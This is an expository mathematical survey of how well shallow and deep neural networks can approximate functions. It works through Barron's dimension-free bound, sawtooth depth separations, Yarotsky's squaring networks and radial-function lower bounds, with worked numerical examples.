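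If a function f has finite C and its inputs lie in a ball of radius r, some one-hidden-layer network with n units approximates f with a mean-square error of at most (2rC)²/n. This holds for every n, every sigmoidal activation function and every probability distribution of inputs on the ball.

The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the bound. For r = 1, C = 10 and a mean-square error of 0.01 (a typical gap of 0.1), the theorem gives n = 20²/0.01 = 40,000 units. Barron noticed just before publication that the constant could be halved, which lowers the figure to 10,000. The number of parameters does grow with d, but only linearly, because each unit has d input weights. With a hundred inputs, 10,000 units have 1,020,001 parameters.

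Accuracy is still expensive. Halving the typical gap takes four times as many units.

### The proof: drawing units at random

The proof uses a sampling argument that Barron credits to Bernard Maurey. If a function is the average of a huge or infinite collection of functions, each with values between −b and b, it can be approximated by the average of n of them drawn at random. At any given input, the expected squared difference between the two averages is at most b²/n, so the expected mean-square error is also at most b²/n, whatever the distribution of inputs. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so some set of n functions achieves this bound. The error in an opinion poll likewise depends on how many people answer, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

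The product cos x₁ · cos x₂ · … · cos x₁₀₀ equals the average of the waves cos(±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x₁₀₀) over all 2¹⁰⁰ choices of signs, which follows from repeatedly applying the rule that turns a product of two cosines into a sum. Writing out the full average would take about 10³⁰ terms. But each wave stays between −1 and 1, so the average of just a hundred waves, with signs chosen by coin toss, approximates the product with an expected mean-square error of at most 0.01. The amplitudes add up to 1 and every frequency vector has length √100 = 10, so this function has C = 10.

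For sigmoidal units Barron needs two more steps. He first turns f(x) − f(0) into an average of waves by drawing each frequency with a probability proportional to amplitude times frequency. The functions in the average are

(C/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ].

Inside the ball, |ω·x| is at most r|ω|, and a cosine is never steeper than 1, so none of these functions exceeds rC. High-frequency cosines would take many steps to follow if the division by |ω| didn't keep them small. This division is why the frequency appears in the definition of C.

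Next he replaces each wave by a staircase. The scaled wave rises and falls by a total of at most rC from the centre of the ball to its edge in either direction, so the heights of the steps add up to at most 2rC. Such a staircase is an average of single steps of height 2rC or −2rC, with each step picked with a probability proportional to its original height. So f(x) − f(0) is an average of step units of this size, the sampling argument applies with b = 2rC, and steep sigmoidal units can approximate the steps. Barron's later improvement comes from subtracting ½ from every step unit, so that its values lie between −½ and ½ instead of 0 and 1.

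The weights stay moderate, unlike those in the proof by Leshno and colleagues. In the example with 40,000 units, each output weight has magnitude at most 20/40,000 = 0.0005. With logistic units, input weights that grow slightly faster than √n are enough to keep the same rate.

Barron also used a lemma of Lee Jones to show that one can build the network one unit at a time and get an error bound of the same form. Each new unit is fitted to the remaining error, while the input weights and biases of the earlier units stay fixed. But the search for the best next unit can still have many local optima, and Barron knew of no algorithm proven to complete it in time polynomial in d. In 1994, Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* gave a favourable bound on the number of examples needed.

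### Why the units must adapt to the target

In Barron's network, the directions of the ridges depend on the target. Older methods fix n functions in advance, such as polynomials or a set of waves, and adjust only the output weights. Networks whose hidden units are drawn at random and frozen before the target is known work the same way. Barron proved that all such methods do much worse on the same class of functions.

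His argument starts from 2n waves, each scaled so that its mean square is 1. The waves are mutually perpendicular, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the region. Combinations of n fixed functions can capture at most n of the 2n units of mean square, which is an average of at most half of the mean square per wave. At least one wave must therefore have a mean-square error of ½ or more, whatever the output weights.

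The number of perpendicular low-frequency waves grows quickly with the dimension. Consider the waves cos(2πk·x) on the cube, where the entries of k are nonnegative whole numbers that add up to at most 3. There are 4 such waves with one input, 286 with ten inputs, and 176,851 with a hundred. So for any 88,000 fixed functions of a hundred inputs, there is a wave for which even their best linear combination leaves an error of at least half the wave's mean square. A one-hidden-layer network needs far fewer units, because each wave is a ridge function with at most three full cycles, and a staircase of about 120 step units approximates it to within 0.1. If the entries of k may add up to 10, about 400 units are enough for any one wave, while more than 20 trillion fixed functions can still be too few.

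Barron found that, for functions of d inputs, n fixed functions cannot reduce the worst mean-square error faster than order (1/n)^(2/d), compared with 1/n for the network. With a hundred inputs, an error that falls at the slower rate halves only when n grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰.

### Sharper rates

Barron's rate is not the best possible when d is small. With one input, n step units achieve a mean-square error of (rC/n)². For d > 1, Barron reported that the worst-case error cannot fall faster than order (1/n)^(1 + 2/d), but he left the exact rate open.

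Siegel and Xu's *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n Widths* settled the corresponding question for ReLU units. For functions that are infinite averages of ReLU units with bounded weights, the best rate for the mean-square error is n^(−1 − 3/d). The improvement over n^(−1) comes from sampling more carefully. Units with similar weights compute similar functions, so one can sort them into groups and draw from every group, much as a pollster draws from every region. In many dimensions, any feasible grouping is too coarse to help much. With 10,000 units, the improvement factor n^(3/d) is about 16 for ten inputs and 1.3 for a hundred, ignoring constants. Siegel showed in 2025 that the same improvement is possible for uniform error.

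The choice of activation function also affects what researchers can prove. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Huang, 2025) reports that Siegel and Xu showed in 2020 that a very wide range of bounded activation functions achieves a typical gap of order n^(−1/4), and that they conjectured n^(−1/2) is possible. Reaching a gap that takes 10,000 units at the faster rate could take 100 million at the slower one.

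More layers do not help much in high dimensions. In *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, Ma and Yang (2026) weight the waves by |ω|^s, where s = 1 gives essentially Barron's class. They show that deep ReLU networks with S non-zero parameters reach an error of about S^(−1/2 − s/d). For s = 1 and d = 100 inputs, the exponent is −0.51, compared with −0.5 in Barron's theorem for one hidden layer. The gain is larger when the target's smoothness s is comparable to d.

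All of these formulas can hide a factor that grows exponentially with d. In *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations*, Schneider, Ullrich and Vybíral (2025) therefore tracked the constants. They built their networks from zigzag waves that cross the whole cube, rather than from small local pieces, and found that the exponential factor disappears in some cases.

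### How large C gets

Barron's theorem bounds the number of units needed in terms of C rather than the number of inputs. But C can itself depend on the number of inputs. In Barron's long list of examples, it grows slowly with the number of inputs for some functions and rapidly for others.

The bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) has C of at most √d. Its Fourier transform is also a bell curve, so C is the average length of a random vector with d independent coordinates of typical size 1. With a hundred inputs, C is therefore at most 10, as in the worked example. The bound also depends on the radius of the region. On the unit ball this function only falls from 1 to 0.61, so a constant would already be a fair approximation. If each of the hundred inputs runs from −1 to 1, the corners are at distance 10 from the centre, and the improved bound becomes (10 × 10)²/0.01, or a million units. This bound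 grows like d², which is much slower than exponential growth.

C is larger for most functions that depend only on the distance from the origin. Barron warned that it is typically exponential in d for these functions, because there is far more room for high frequencies in many dimensions than in few. Ordinary smoothness does not prevent this. A function with slightly more than d/2 continuous derivatives has a finite C on any ball, but the bound on C is a sum of exponentially many terms, one for each partial derivative of that order.

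Growth like a power of d can also require a very large number of units. For a decision tree on d yes-or-no inputs with T nodes, Barron obtained the bound rC ≤ πdT. For a tree with 50 nodes and 100 inputs, 25 billion units are then enough to guarantee a mean-square error of 0.01. That number is an upper limit, and a much smaller network may achieve the same error.

A target with a large C is not necessarily hard to approximate. C is finite only if the target's slope is continuous, so a single ReLU unit has infinite C on any region that contains its kink. One step unit can compute the majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half of its d yes-or-no inputs are on, yet the sum of the amplitudes of the function's waves grows faster than any fixed power of d.

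This is one reason "Barron space" now has two definitions, which *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) compares. The spectral definition follows Barron and limits the Fourier transform. The integral definition includes every function that can be written as an infinite-width network with a finite total of weights, so it includes any single ReLU unit. For ReLU units, the spectral condition with |ω|² implies the integral one, but the condition with |ω| does not. Barron's theorem still covers ReLU networks because two ReLU units can act as one sigmoidal unit, though this doubles n.

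### Do these functions escape the curse?

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, disputes the claim, made in many papers, that Barron's class escapes the curse of dimensionality. For a class with k orders of smoothness in d dimensions, n parameters usually give an error of about n^(−k/d). Barron's typical error of n^(−1/2) fits this pattern if k = d/2. So if Barron functions are in some sense d/2 times smooth, their rate is the usual one for that smoothness and doesn't show that they escape the curse.

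Functions with a finite C need not be very smooth in the ordinary sense. One example, as a function of a hundred inputs, is the sum of cos(2ʲx₁)/(2ʲj²) over j = 1, 2, 3, …. Amplitude times frequency is 1/j² for each wave, so C is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Differentiating twice multiplies each amplitude by the square of the frequency, giving 2ʲ/j². These amplitudes grow without limit, and the function has no second derivative anywhere. If it were classified only by its one bounded derivative, it would fall among targets that can take 10⁹⁹ units.

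Schavemaker accepts that Barron functions escape the curse of dimensionality when smoothness is measured classically, but doubts that classical smoothness is the right measure for one-hidden-layer networks. He defines a different kind of smoothness, which treats variation with direction separately from variation with distance from the origin, and proves that every Barron function has it. The example above makes the idea plausible, because the function is rough only along x₁, and one-hidden-layer networks are good at approximating functions that are rough in a single direction.

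The best reply is Barron's own lower bound, which shows that methods with fixed features suffer from the curse of dimensionality on the same functions, under the same measure of error. A network that adapts its units can exploit whatever hidden smoothness the class has, while these methods cannot. Schavemaker's theorem is therefore better read as explaining why networks escape the curse than as refuting that they do. One can call almost any class "smooth" after finding a method that approximates it well, but the label does not change the number of units saved.

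His objection does hold against the stronger claim, sometimes made, that neural networks escape the curse for smooth functions in general. Maiorov's bound rules that out. Combined with Barron's theorem, the bound also shows that for targets needing very many units, the exponential growth with dimension appears in C instead of in the number of cells. For example, if a target needs 10³⁰ units for a mean-square error of 0.01, then (rC)²/0.01 must be at least 10³⁰, so rC is at least 10¹⁴.

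How often practical targets have a small C is an open question. Barron was hopeful because scientists and engineers tend to build functions by adding, multiplying and composing simpler ones, and he showed that C often stays manageable under these operations. Checking whether C is small for a real task is hard because estimating the Fourier transform of an unknown function of a hundred inputs is also subject to the curse of dimensionality.

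## A sawtooth wave: what repeated composition saves

Extra layers save very few parameters for Barron's class of functions in many dimensions, but for some other targets they save nearly all of the units. The simplest such target is a zigzag function of one input with many teeth, which a deep network makes by folding.

### Folding an interval

The tent map is the function

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

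on the interval from 0 to 1. It takes two ReLU units. Up to x = ½ only the first unit is active, and T(x) = 2x. From there on the second unit changes the slope from 2 to −2, so T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph goes up from 0 to 1 and back down to 0.

The values of T lie between 0 and 1, so we can feed them back into T. Let T₂(x) = T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so the graph of T₂ traces a full tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) goes back from 1 to 0, so the graph traces the tent again in reverse. On the four quarters of the interval, T₂ equals 4x, 2 − 4x, 4x − 2 and 4 − 4x. Applying T once more gives T₃, which has eight pieces with slopes of 8 and −8. For example, T takes 0.3 to 0.6, then to 0.8, then to 0.4, so T₃(0.3) = 0.4.

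Each round doubles the number of pieces and adds one hidden layer of two units, so after k rounds Tₖ has 2ᵏ pieces and the network has k hidden layers and 2k units. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this construction and noted that all the rounds can share the same weights, so a single two-unit network can compute Tₖ by running k times, taking its previous output as input after the first run.

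In a one-hidden-layer network with one input, each ReLU unit has at most one kink. A weighted sum of units can have a kink only where one of the units does, so n units give at most n + 1 pieces. Computing T₁₀, which has 1,024 pieces, takes at least 1,023 units in one layer, compared with 20 units in ten layers. T₂₀ takes at least 1,048,575 units in one layer, compared with 40 in twenty. The deep network for T₁₀ has 61 parameters, while a one-hidden-layer network with 1,024 units has 3,073.

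*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect with several inputs as folding. A layer that computes |x₁| and |x₂| folds the plane into a quarter of itself, so any pattern that later layers produce on that quarter appears in all four quarters of the original plane. Applying the tent map ten times to each of two inputs takes four units per layer, or 40 in all, and T₁₀(x₁) + T₁₀(x₂) has 1,024 × 1,024 flat pieces, more than a million. With two inputs, one hidden layer of n units can make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, because n straight lines cut a plane into at most that many parts, so 40 units can make at most 821.

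### How much each layer saves

Telgarsky's counting rule covers any number of layers. Adding two functions of one variable with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give pq. So a ReLU network with L hidden layers of m units each has at most (2m)ᴸ pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

The sawtooth T₂₀ shows what this means in practice. One hidden layer of 1,024 units can compute T₁₀, with one unit for the kink at 0 and one for each kink inside the interval. Two such layers in a row compute T₂₀. Other ways of dividing the twenty rounds give these networks:

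| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

Each width is exactly twice the minimum that the rule allows, so a better construction could at most halve it. Most of the saving comes from adding the second hidden layer, and layers beyond the tenth save nothing more.

### From exact computation to approximation

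So far the network had to compute the sawtooth exactly. Counting crossings shows that a small shallow network cannot come close to it either.

The sawtooth Tₖ crosses the height ½ exactly 2ᵏ times. Between neighbouring crossings it forms a triangle above or below that height, ½ tall and 1/2ᵏ wide. A continuous function g with p straight pieces crosses ½ at most p times, because each piece crosses it at most once. If p is no more than a quarter of 2ᵏ, g must stay on one side of ½ over many stretches where the sawtooth keeps alternating. On these stretches, every other triangle is on the opposite side from g, so the area between g and the sawtooth is at least the area of those triangles. There are about 2ᵏ/4 of them, each with area 1/(4 × 2ᵏ), so their total area is about 1/16.

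A one-hidden-layer network with 262,000 units therefore has an average error of about 1/16 or more when the target is T₂₀. For the same target, a network that always outputs ½ has an average error of ¼.

Telgarsky first stated the result for classification. On 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labelled alternately 0 and 1, the deep network gets every label right, but every ReLU network with L hidden layers of at most 2^((k − 3)/L − 1) units each misclassifies at least a sixth of the points. For k = 20 and one hidden layer, this applies to every network with up to 65,536 units.

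The better-known version came a year later, when Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, compared two depths that both grow. With the layers converted to hidden layers, and the output counted as a unit, the theorem is this:

For every k and every number of inputs d, there is a function f that no ReLU network with at most k − 1 hidden layers and at most 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64 over the cube. A deeper ReLU network computes f exactly, using 2k³ + 7 hidden layers with at most two units in each and 3k³ + 12 units in all.

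The function f is a sawtooth in the first input and doesn't depend on the others. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,007 hidden layers and 24,012 units, and no network with 19 hidden layers and a million units comes close to it. With k = 10, the theorem shows no saving, because the deep network has 3,012 units and the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024. An average error of 1/64 also implies a mean-square error of at least 1/4,096.

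The power is as large as k³ because the theorem also covers shallower networks whose units take the maximum of their inputs or apply a function made of polynomial pieces, as well as sums of decision trees. For ReLU units alone, about k² layers are enough, and *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) states the result in this form. The theorem does not cover the logistic function, which is not made of polynomial pieces.

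### Squares, products and smooth functions

Few people need a sawtooth with a million teeth. But Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, found that sawtooths add up to a parabola:

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − T₃(x)/64 − …

for every x from 0 to 1. To see why, start with the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is the function x. It lies above the parabola, with the largest gap, ¼, in the middle. Subtracting T(x)/4 pulls the line down by exactly that much at x = ½ and leaves the ends where they are. The result is two straight pieces that meet the parabola at 0, ½ and 1. In general, a chord across an interval of length h is h²/4 above the parabola at the midpoint. Halving the intervals thus makes the gaps four times smaller, and the next correction is a row of twice as many triangles, each a quarter as tall. That is the next sawtooth, divided by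 the next power of 4.

At x = 0.3, three terms give 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375, compared with the true value of 0.09.

After m terms the uniform error is 2^(−2m − 2). Nine terms bring it below one in a million, since 2^(−20) is about 0.00000095. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses at most five units per layer: three to compute the next sawtooth, one to pass x along and one to keep the running total. Nine hidden layers therefore have at most 45 units in total.

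The number of straight pieces limits how accurately a network with one hidden layer can approximate the parabola. Over an interval of length h, the best straight line has a maximum error of h²/8, half that of the chord, because it can run partly above the curve and partly below it. An error of one in a million requires h to be at most 0.00283, and so 354 pieces and at least 353 units. For an error of one in a trillion, the deep network needs 19 terms and at most 95 units, while the shallow one needs more than 350,000 units. Going from six correct digits to twelve roughly doubles the size of the deep network and multiplies the size of the shallow one by about a thousand.

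Products can be computed from squares, as in the example with Kolmogorov's formula. Three copies of the squaring network side by side, for x, y and x + y, can therefore multiply two numbers, once the inputs are scaled to fit the interval. Repeated multiplication gives powers, which combine into polynomials. To approximate a general smooth function, Yarotsky covers the cube with a grid of overlapping patches and uses a Taylor polynomial on each patch, matching the function's value and derivatives at one point. The network multiplies each polynomial by a bump that fades to zero at the edge of its patch, then adds the results. If the function has d inputs and r bounded derivatives, this takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) ln(1/ε) units, in a number of layers that grows like ln(1/ε).

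Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate that DeVore and colleagues found for methods whose parameters depend continuously on the target, so the curse of dimensionality remains. But networks with a fixed number of layers can do worse. Yarotsky proved that with H hidden layers, every twice-differentiable nonlinear target needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2H)) ReLU units. The deep network is therefore sure to need fewer units than a network with one hidden layer at small errors when r is more than 2d. This means at least three derivatives for one input and more than two hundred for a hundred inputs.

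This advantage also depends on the activation function. The proof by Leshno and colleagues shows that two logistic units in a single hidden layer can approximate x² as closely as desired, though with huge output weights. Yarotsky notes that one hidden layer of smooth units reaches the rate ε^(−d/r). So for smooth targets, depth mainly compensates for ReLU pieces being linear. The parabola is also an especially favourable case. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks from the Hierarchical Basis Perspective* (2021) shows that, within one architecture of this type, only quadratic functions reach the exponential rate.

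### Is the sawtooth too steep to matter?

The slope of Tₖ is ±2ᵏ, so two inputs to T₂₀ that are a millionth apart can give outputs of 0 and 1. Barron's C grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ, so his theorem does not guarantee a small network for this target. Precision is also a problem because each round uses up one binary digit of the input. If x has only twenty digits after the binary point, T₂₀(x) is always 0 or 1 and T₂₁(x) is always 0. Telgarsky warned that the benefit of depth can disappear in a simple statistical analysis based on the Lipschitz constant.

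Yarotsky's identity partly answers this objection. Dividing the s-th sawtooth by 4ˢ reduces its slope from 2ˢ to 1/2ˢ, and the sum is a parabola whose slope never exceeds 2. But the saving is then large only when the required error is very small. At an error of 0.01, a parabola needs only four pieces, so one hidden layer works well.

Depth also does not let a small network represent every rapidly changing function. Telgarsky proved that if one labels on the order of k⁹ points at random, a network of the size used in the theorem will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. A deep network can produce as many as 2ᵏ pieces in the sawtooth only because they are all copies of one another.

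### How many pieces ordinary networks have

A more practical objection is that ordinary networks may never come near these numbers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a ReLU network with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the total number of units, however the units are divided into layers. Each unit adds a kink wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. The usual random weights keep slopes roughly constant from layer to layer, so each unit's sum crosses zero only a few times. The tent map doubles the slope at every layer, so the sums in its later units cross zero many times.

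Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces exactly along lines through the input space. The networks started with about one piece per unit. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of the number of units while the networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. The theorem covers only the initial weights, and the evidence about training comes from one easy task. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a companion paper by Hanin and Rolnick found similar behaviour with more dimensions, and in some experiments the shallow networks had slightly more pieces than the deep ones.

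The sawtooth is also fragile. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, and most of the teeth disappeared. As Montúfar and colleagues had argued, the pieces survive any small enough change in the weights, but the pieces of T₂₀ are only a millionth wide, so the change has to be tiny.

These findings concern training (question 6), whereas Telgarsky's lower bound covers every possible setting of the weights, so no training method could make a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a thousand units follow T₂₀. Hanin and Rolnick do cast doubt on the idea that deep networks succeed in practice because they have exponentially many pieces.

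Training can use these many linear pieces if the network's design guarantees them. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023), each layer computes a lopsided tent, and training moves the tent's peak instead of changing the weights directly. k layers give 2ᵏ pieces wherever the peaks are. With five hidden layers of four units each, Milkert and colleagues approximated convex functions of one input with errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of networks of the same size with ordinary random starts. They describe their extension to many inputs as preliminary.

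### Later versions

Telgarsky considered it a weakness that the theorem gives only one hard function for each k. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) replaces that function with a continuous family for ReLU networks, and raises the number of units the shallower network needs from about 2ᵏ to about 2^(k²) for the same pair of depths. Krishnan and Mossel's *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) gives a similar result for n inputs that are each 0 or 1. A network of constant width and about n layers computes their function, while any network of width w and depth D that computes it must have wᴰ at least of order 2ⁿ. The bound holds only for exact computation, because small circuits of constant depth can produce the output rounded even to exponentially high precision.

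These results all compare a fixed or slowly growing depth with one that grows much faster. The sawtooth cannot show an exponential gap between one hidden layer and two, because adding a second layer reduces the number of units from 2ᵏ to about 2 × 2^(k/2), which is still exponential in k. Showing such a gap between two fixed depths requires a different target function with many inputs.

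## A rapidly oscillating radial function: one hidden layer against two

Researchers studied what a single extra layer can save by using radial functions of many inputs, which depend only on the distance from the origin. A radial function has the form g(|x|), where |x| is the length of the input x, so it is constant on each sphere around the origin. A first-layer unit instead computes a ridge function, which varies in only one direction.

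Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, use the target

F(x) = sin(4π√d |x|²).

They measure the mean-square error under the standard Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a hundred inputs, |x|² is typically between about 86 and 114. The sine completes a full wave whenever |x|² grows by 0.05, so it goes through about 560 waves over that range.

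### Two hidden layers: square, add, apply the wave

For the input (3, 4), the squared coordinates 9 and 16 add up to 25, the square of the distance 5 from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the squared distance in the same way. Its first hidden layer has a group of ReLU units for each coordinate, and the weighted sum of each group approximates the parabola t² with short straight pieces. Each unit in the second layer can then receive the total over all the groups, which is approximately |x|². This leaves a function of one variable, the sine curve, which the second layer also approximates with short straight pieces.

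The first layer has to be accurate, because the sine magnifies any error in |x|² by up to 4π√d, or about 126 for a hundred inputs. For an overall error of 0.01, Bortolotto and colleagues require |x|² to be correct to within about 0.00002. Gaussian inputs can also lie arbitrarily far out, where the straight pieces end. But such inputs are rare, and the network's output stays between −1 and 1 there, as does the target, so they add little to the average error. For a root-mean-square error of ε, the width is at most of the order of

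d^(5/2) (d + ln(1/ε)) / ε,

which for a fixed error grows like d^(7/2).

One hidden layer would be enough for |x|², because it is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate. It would also be enough for a sine of a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a ridge function. The difficulty comes from applying the sine after adding up the squares.

### Why one hidden layer fails

The proof bounds how much any single unit can contribute. The correlation of two functions here means the average of their product over the inputs. Units with almost no correlation with the target can hardly reduce the error.

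Rotating the inputs changes neither the Gaussian distribution nor F. A ridge function and its rotated copies therefore all have the same correlation with F, and so does their average. That average is a radial function and is usually tiny.

For example, x₁² − 1 is a ridge function with a mean square of 2. Its rotated copies are (v·x)² − 1 for all unit vectors v, and their average is |x|²/d − 1, which has a mean square of 2/d. With d = 100 inputs, averaging leaves 1% of the original mean square.

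Higher powers lose far more. Under the Gaussian distribution, any function with a finite mean square splits into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, known as its Hermite expansion. These parts are perpendicular, so the mean squares of the parts add up to the mean square of the whole. The example x₁² − 1 has only a part of degree 2. For a ridge function, averaging over rotations removes every part of odd degree and leaves a fraction K_m of the mean square of each part of even degree m, where

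K_m = [1 · 3 · 5 · … · (m − 1)] / [d (d + 2) (d + 4) … (d + m − 2)].

With a hundred inputs, K₂ is 0.01, K₄ is about 0.0003 and K₁₀ is about 0.00000008. For m = d, the formula is a product of d/2 fractions, the largest of which is ½, so K_d is at most 2^(−d/2). K_m is even smaller for higher degrees.

The target, however, has a fixed share of its mean square at degree d or higher. Bortolotto and colleagues prove this by showing that no polynomial of lower degree comes close to it. Since F is radial, only polynomials in |x|² of degree below d/2 matter. With a hundred inputs, such a polynomial has at most 49 zeros, while the sine has about 800 half-waves between |x|² = 90 and |x|² = 110, a range that contains about half of all inputs. The polynomial must therefore have the opposite sign from the sine on more than 300 of these half-waves, where it approximates the sine no better than a constant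 zero would. The argument resembles Telgarsky's count of crossings, with zeros of a polynomial in place of straight pieces.

It remains to add up the contributions. Let A² be the mean square of the target's part of degree d and above, and let M be the largest root-mean-square output of any unit, after multiplication by its output weight. A network with n units then has a mean-square error of at least

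A² − 2nMA√K_d.

The first term is the error that remains if the units contribute nothing at high degree, and the second is the most that n units can subtract from it. Reducing the error to A²/2 therefore takes at least A/(4M√K_d) units, which is on the order of 2^(d/4)/M.

M appears in the bound because a unit with a tiny correlation could still matter if its output weight were enormous, as in the proof by Leshno and colleagues. Bortolotto and colleagues therefore limit all parameters to the order of d + ln(1/ε), a limit that the network with two hidden layers also obeys. One hidden layer then needs a width of at least the order of

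2^(d/4) / (d + ln(1/ε))².

With ε = 0.01 and all constants omitted, the two formulas give these widths:

| Number of inputs | One hidden layer, at least | Two hidden layers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 400 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

These numbers show no saving for a hundred inputs, but the estimate of K_d is loose. The product is exactly 2^(1−d), by a standard identity for the gamma function. For example, it is ½ for d = 2, 3/24 = ⅛ for d = 4 and 15/480 = 1/32 for d = 6. Using the exact value raises the lower bound to the order of 2^(d/2)/d², or about 7 × 10¹⁰ units for a hundred inputs and 7 × 10⁵⁴ for four hundred. The omitted constants could still determine whether there is a saving for a hundred inputs, but not for four hundred.

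Bortolotto and colleagues verified all their results in Lean, writing the formal proofs with help from two language models, Claude Fable and GPT Sol.

### Two older proofs

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, gave the first proof of this kind for continuous inputs with no limit on the weights. For every large enough d, they found a target and an input distribution for which two hidden layers of width on the order of d^(19/4) are enough. Every one-hidden-layer network of width up to ce^(cd) has a mean-square error of at least c on the same target, for a fixed constant c > 0. This holds even if each unit in the one-hidden-layer network has a different activation function, chosen to suit the target.

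Eldan and Shamir's argument uses the Fourier transform. A ridge function is made of waves that all point in the same direction, so its Fourier transform lies on one line through the origin. They chose the input distribution so that weighting the error by it thickens each line into a tube. The Fourier transform of a network with n units then lies inside n tubes. In d dimensions, a tube covers only about e^(−d) of a large sphere around the origin, whereas the Fourier transform of a radial function spreads evenly over the sphere. Unless n is exponentially large, the tubes miss nearly all of the target's high frequencies.

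To give the target enough high frequencies, the construction uses about d² thin spherical shells, with the value +1 or −1 on each. Random signs work on average, so some choice of signs works, but the proof does not give one explicitly. The input distribution is also artificial. Its density is the square of the Fourier transform of a ball and has heavy tails, so inputs very far from the origin are much more common than under a Gaussian.

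Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, found a much shorter proof with an explicit target, and Bortolotto and colleagues follow its strategy. The input is a pair of points x and x′, each spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is sin(πd³ x·x′). Since both points have length 1,

x·x′ = ½|x + x′|² − 1,

so the target is really a radial function of the sum x + x′. Two hidden layers of width 16πd⁵/ε are enough for an error of ε. If no weight exceeds 2ᵈ, one hidden layer needs at least 2^(cd log d) units for some positive constant c, which grows even faster than an exponential.

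### Dimension, steepness or accuracy

All three targets get steeper as the number of inputs, d, grows. Daniely's has a slope of order d³, and the Gaussian target has a slope of about 8πd at a typical input, or about 2,500 for a hundred inputs. It is therefore not obvious whether the targets are hard to approximate because they have many inputs or because they are steep.

In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) pointed out that rescaling doesn't settle the matter. Dividing a target with Lipschitz constant L by L reduces its slope to at most 1, but also divides the mean-square error in the lower bound by L². For example, dividing the radial form of Daniely's target by 2πd³ gives sin(2πd³|x|²)/(2πd³), which has slope at most 2 on the unit ball. With a hundred inputs, its values lie between −0.00000016 and 0.00000016, so a constant zero approximates it accurately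 enough for almost any purpose. Stretching the input region by L instead also reduces the slope to at most 1 and leaves the error unchanged, but it makes the region L times as wide.

They therefore asked whether a target can be exponentially hard for one hidden layer and easy for two if its steepness, the required error and the size of the region all stay fixed as d grows. Geometry suggests that radial functions should qualify, since a solid with flat faces needs exponentially many faces to approximate a ball closely. Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved that they do not. For every radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball, one hidden layer achieves a uniform error of ε with a width of

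exp(C ε^(−9) ln(d/ε)), for some constant C.

For fixed ε this is a fixed power of d.

The construction reverses the lower-bound argument. Averaging the ridge function exp(w·x) over all directions w of length 1 gives the radial function 1 + |x|²/(2d) + |x|⁴/(8d(d + 2)) + …, and about 36/ε² random directions are enough to approximate this average, however many inputs there are. Combining several copies with different scalings isolates each even power of |x|, but this requires dividing by the power's small coefficient. By a version of Weierstrass's theorem, combinations of even powers can approximate any continuous radial function. A slowly varying target needs only low powers, whose coefficients are large enough for the powers to be recovered, but a rapidly oscillating target needs high powers, whose coefficients are almost zero.

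The result is weaker in practice than "polynomial width" suggests. For an error of 0.1, the exponent of d in the width bound is C times a billion. Even with C = 1, d raised to a billion is larger than 2ᵈ until d reaches about 35 billion. Safran, Eldan and Shamir think the exponent 9 can be lowered, but they show that no width bound polynomial in both d and 1/ε can hold for all such radial functions. In particular, approximating the cone max(0, 1 − |x|), which has no oscillations, to an error of order 1/d⁶ takes exponentially many units under a suitable heavy-tailed distribution.

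Another argument also shows that oscillation is not essential. A wave with 2m + 2 jumps is a sum of 2m + 2 ball functions, each of which is constant inside some ball and zero outside it. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021), which also studies training on such targets, uses this sum to prove a lower bound. If r units could approximate each ball function closely enough, (2m + 2)r units could approximate the wave. So if the wave needs exponentially many units, at least one of the ball functions does too, although the error allowed for each one shrinks as the number of jumps grows.

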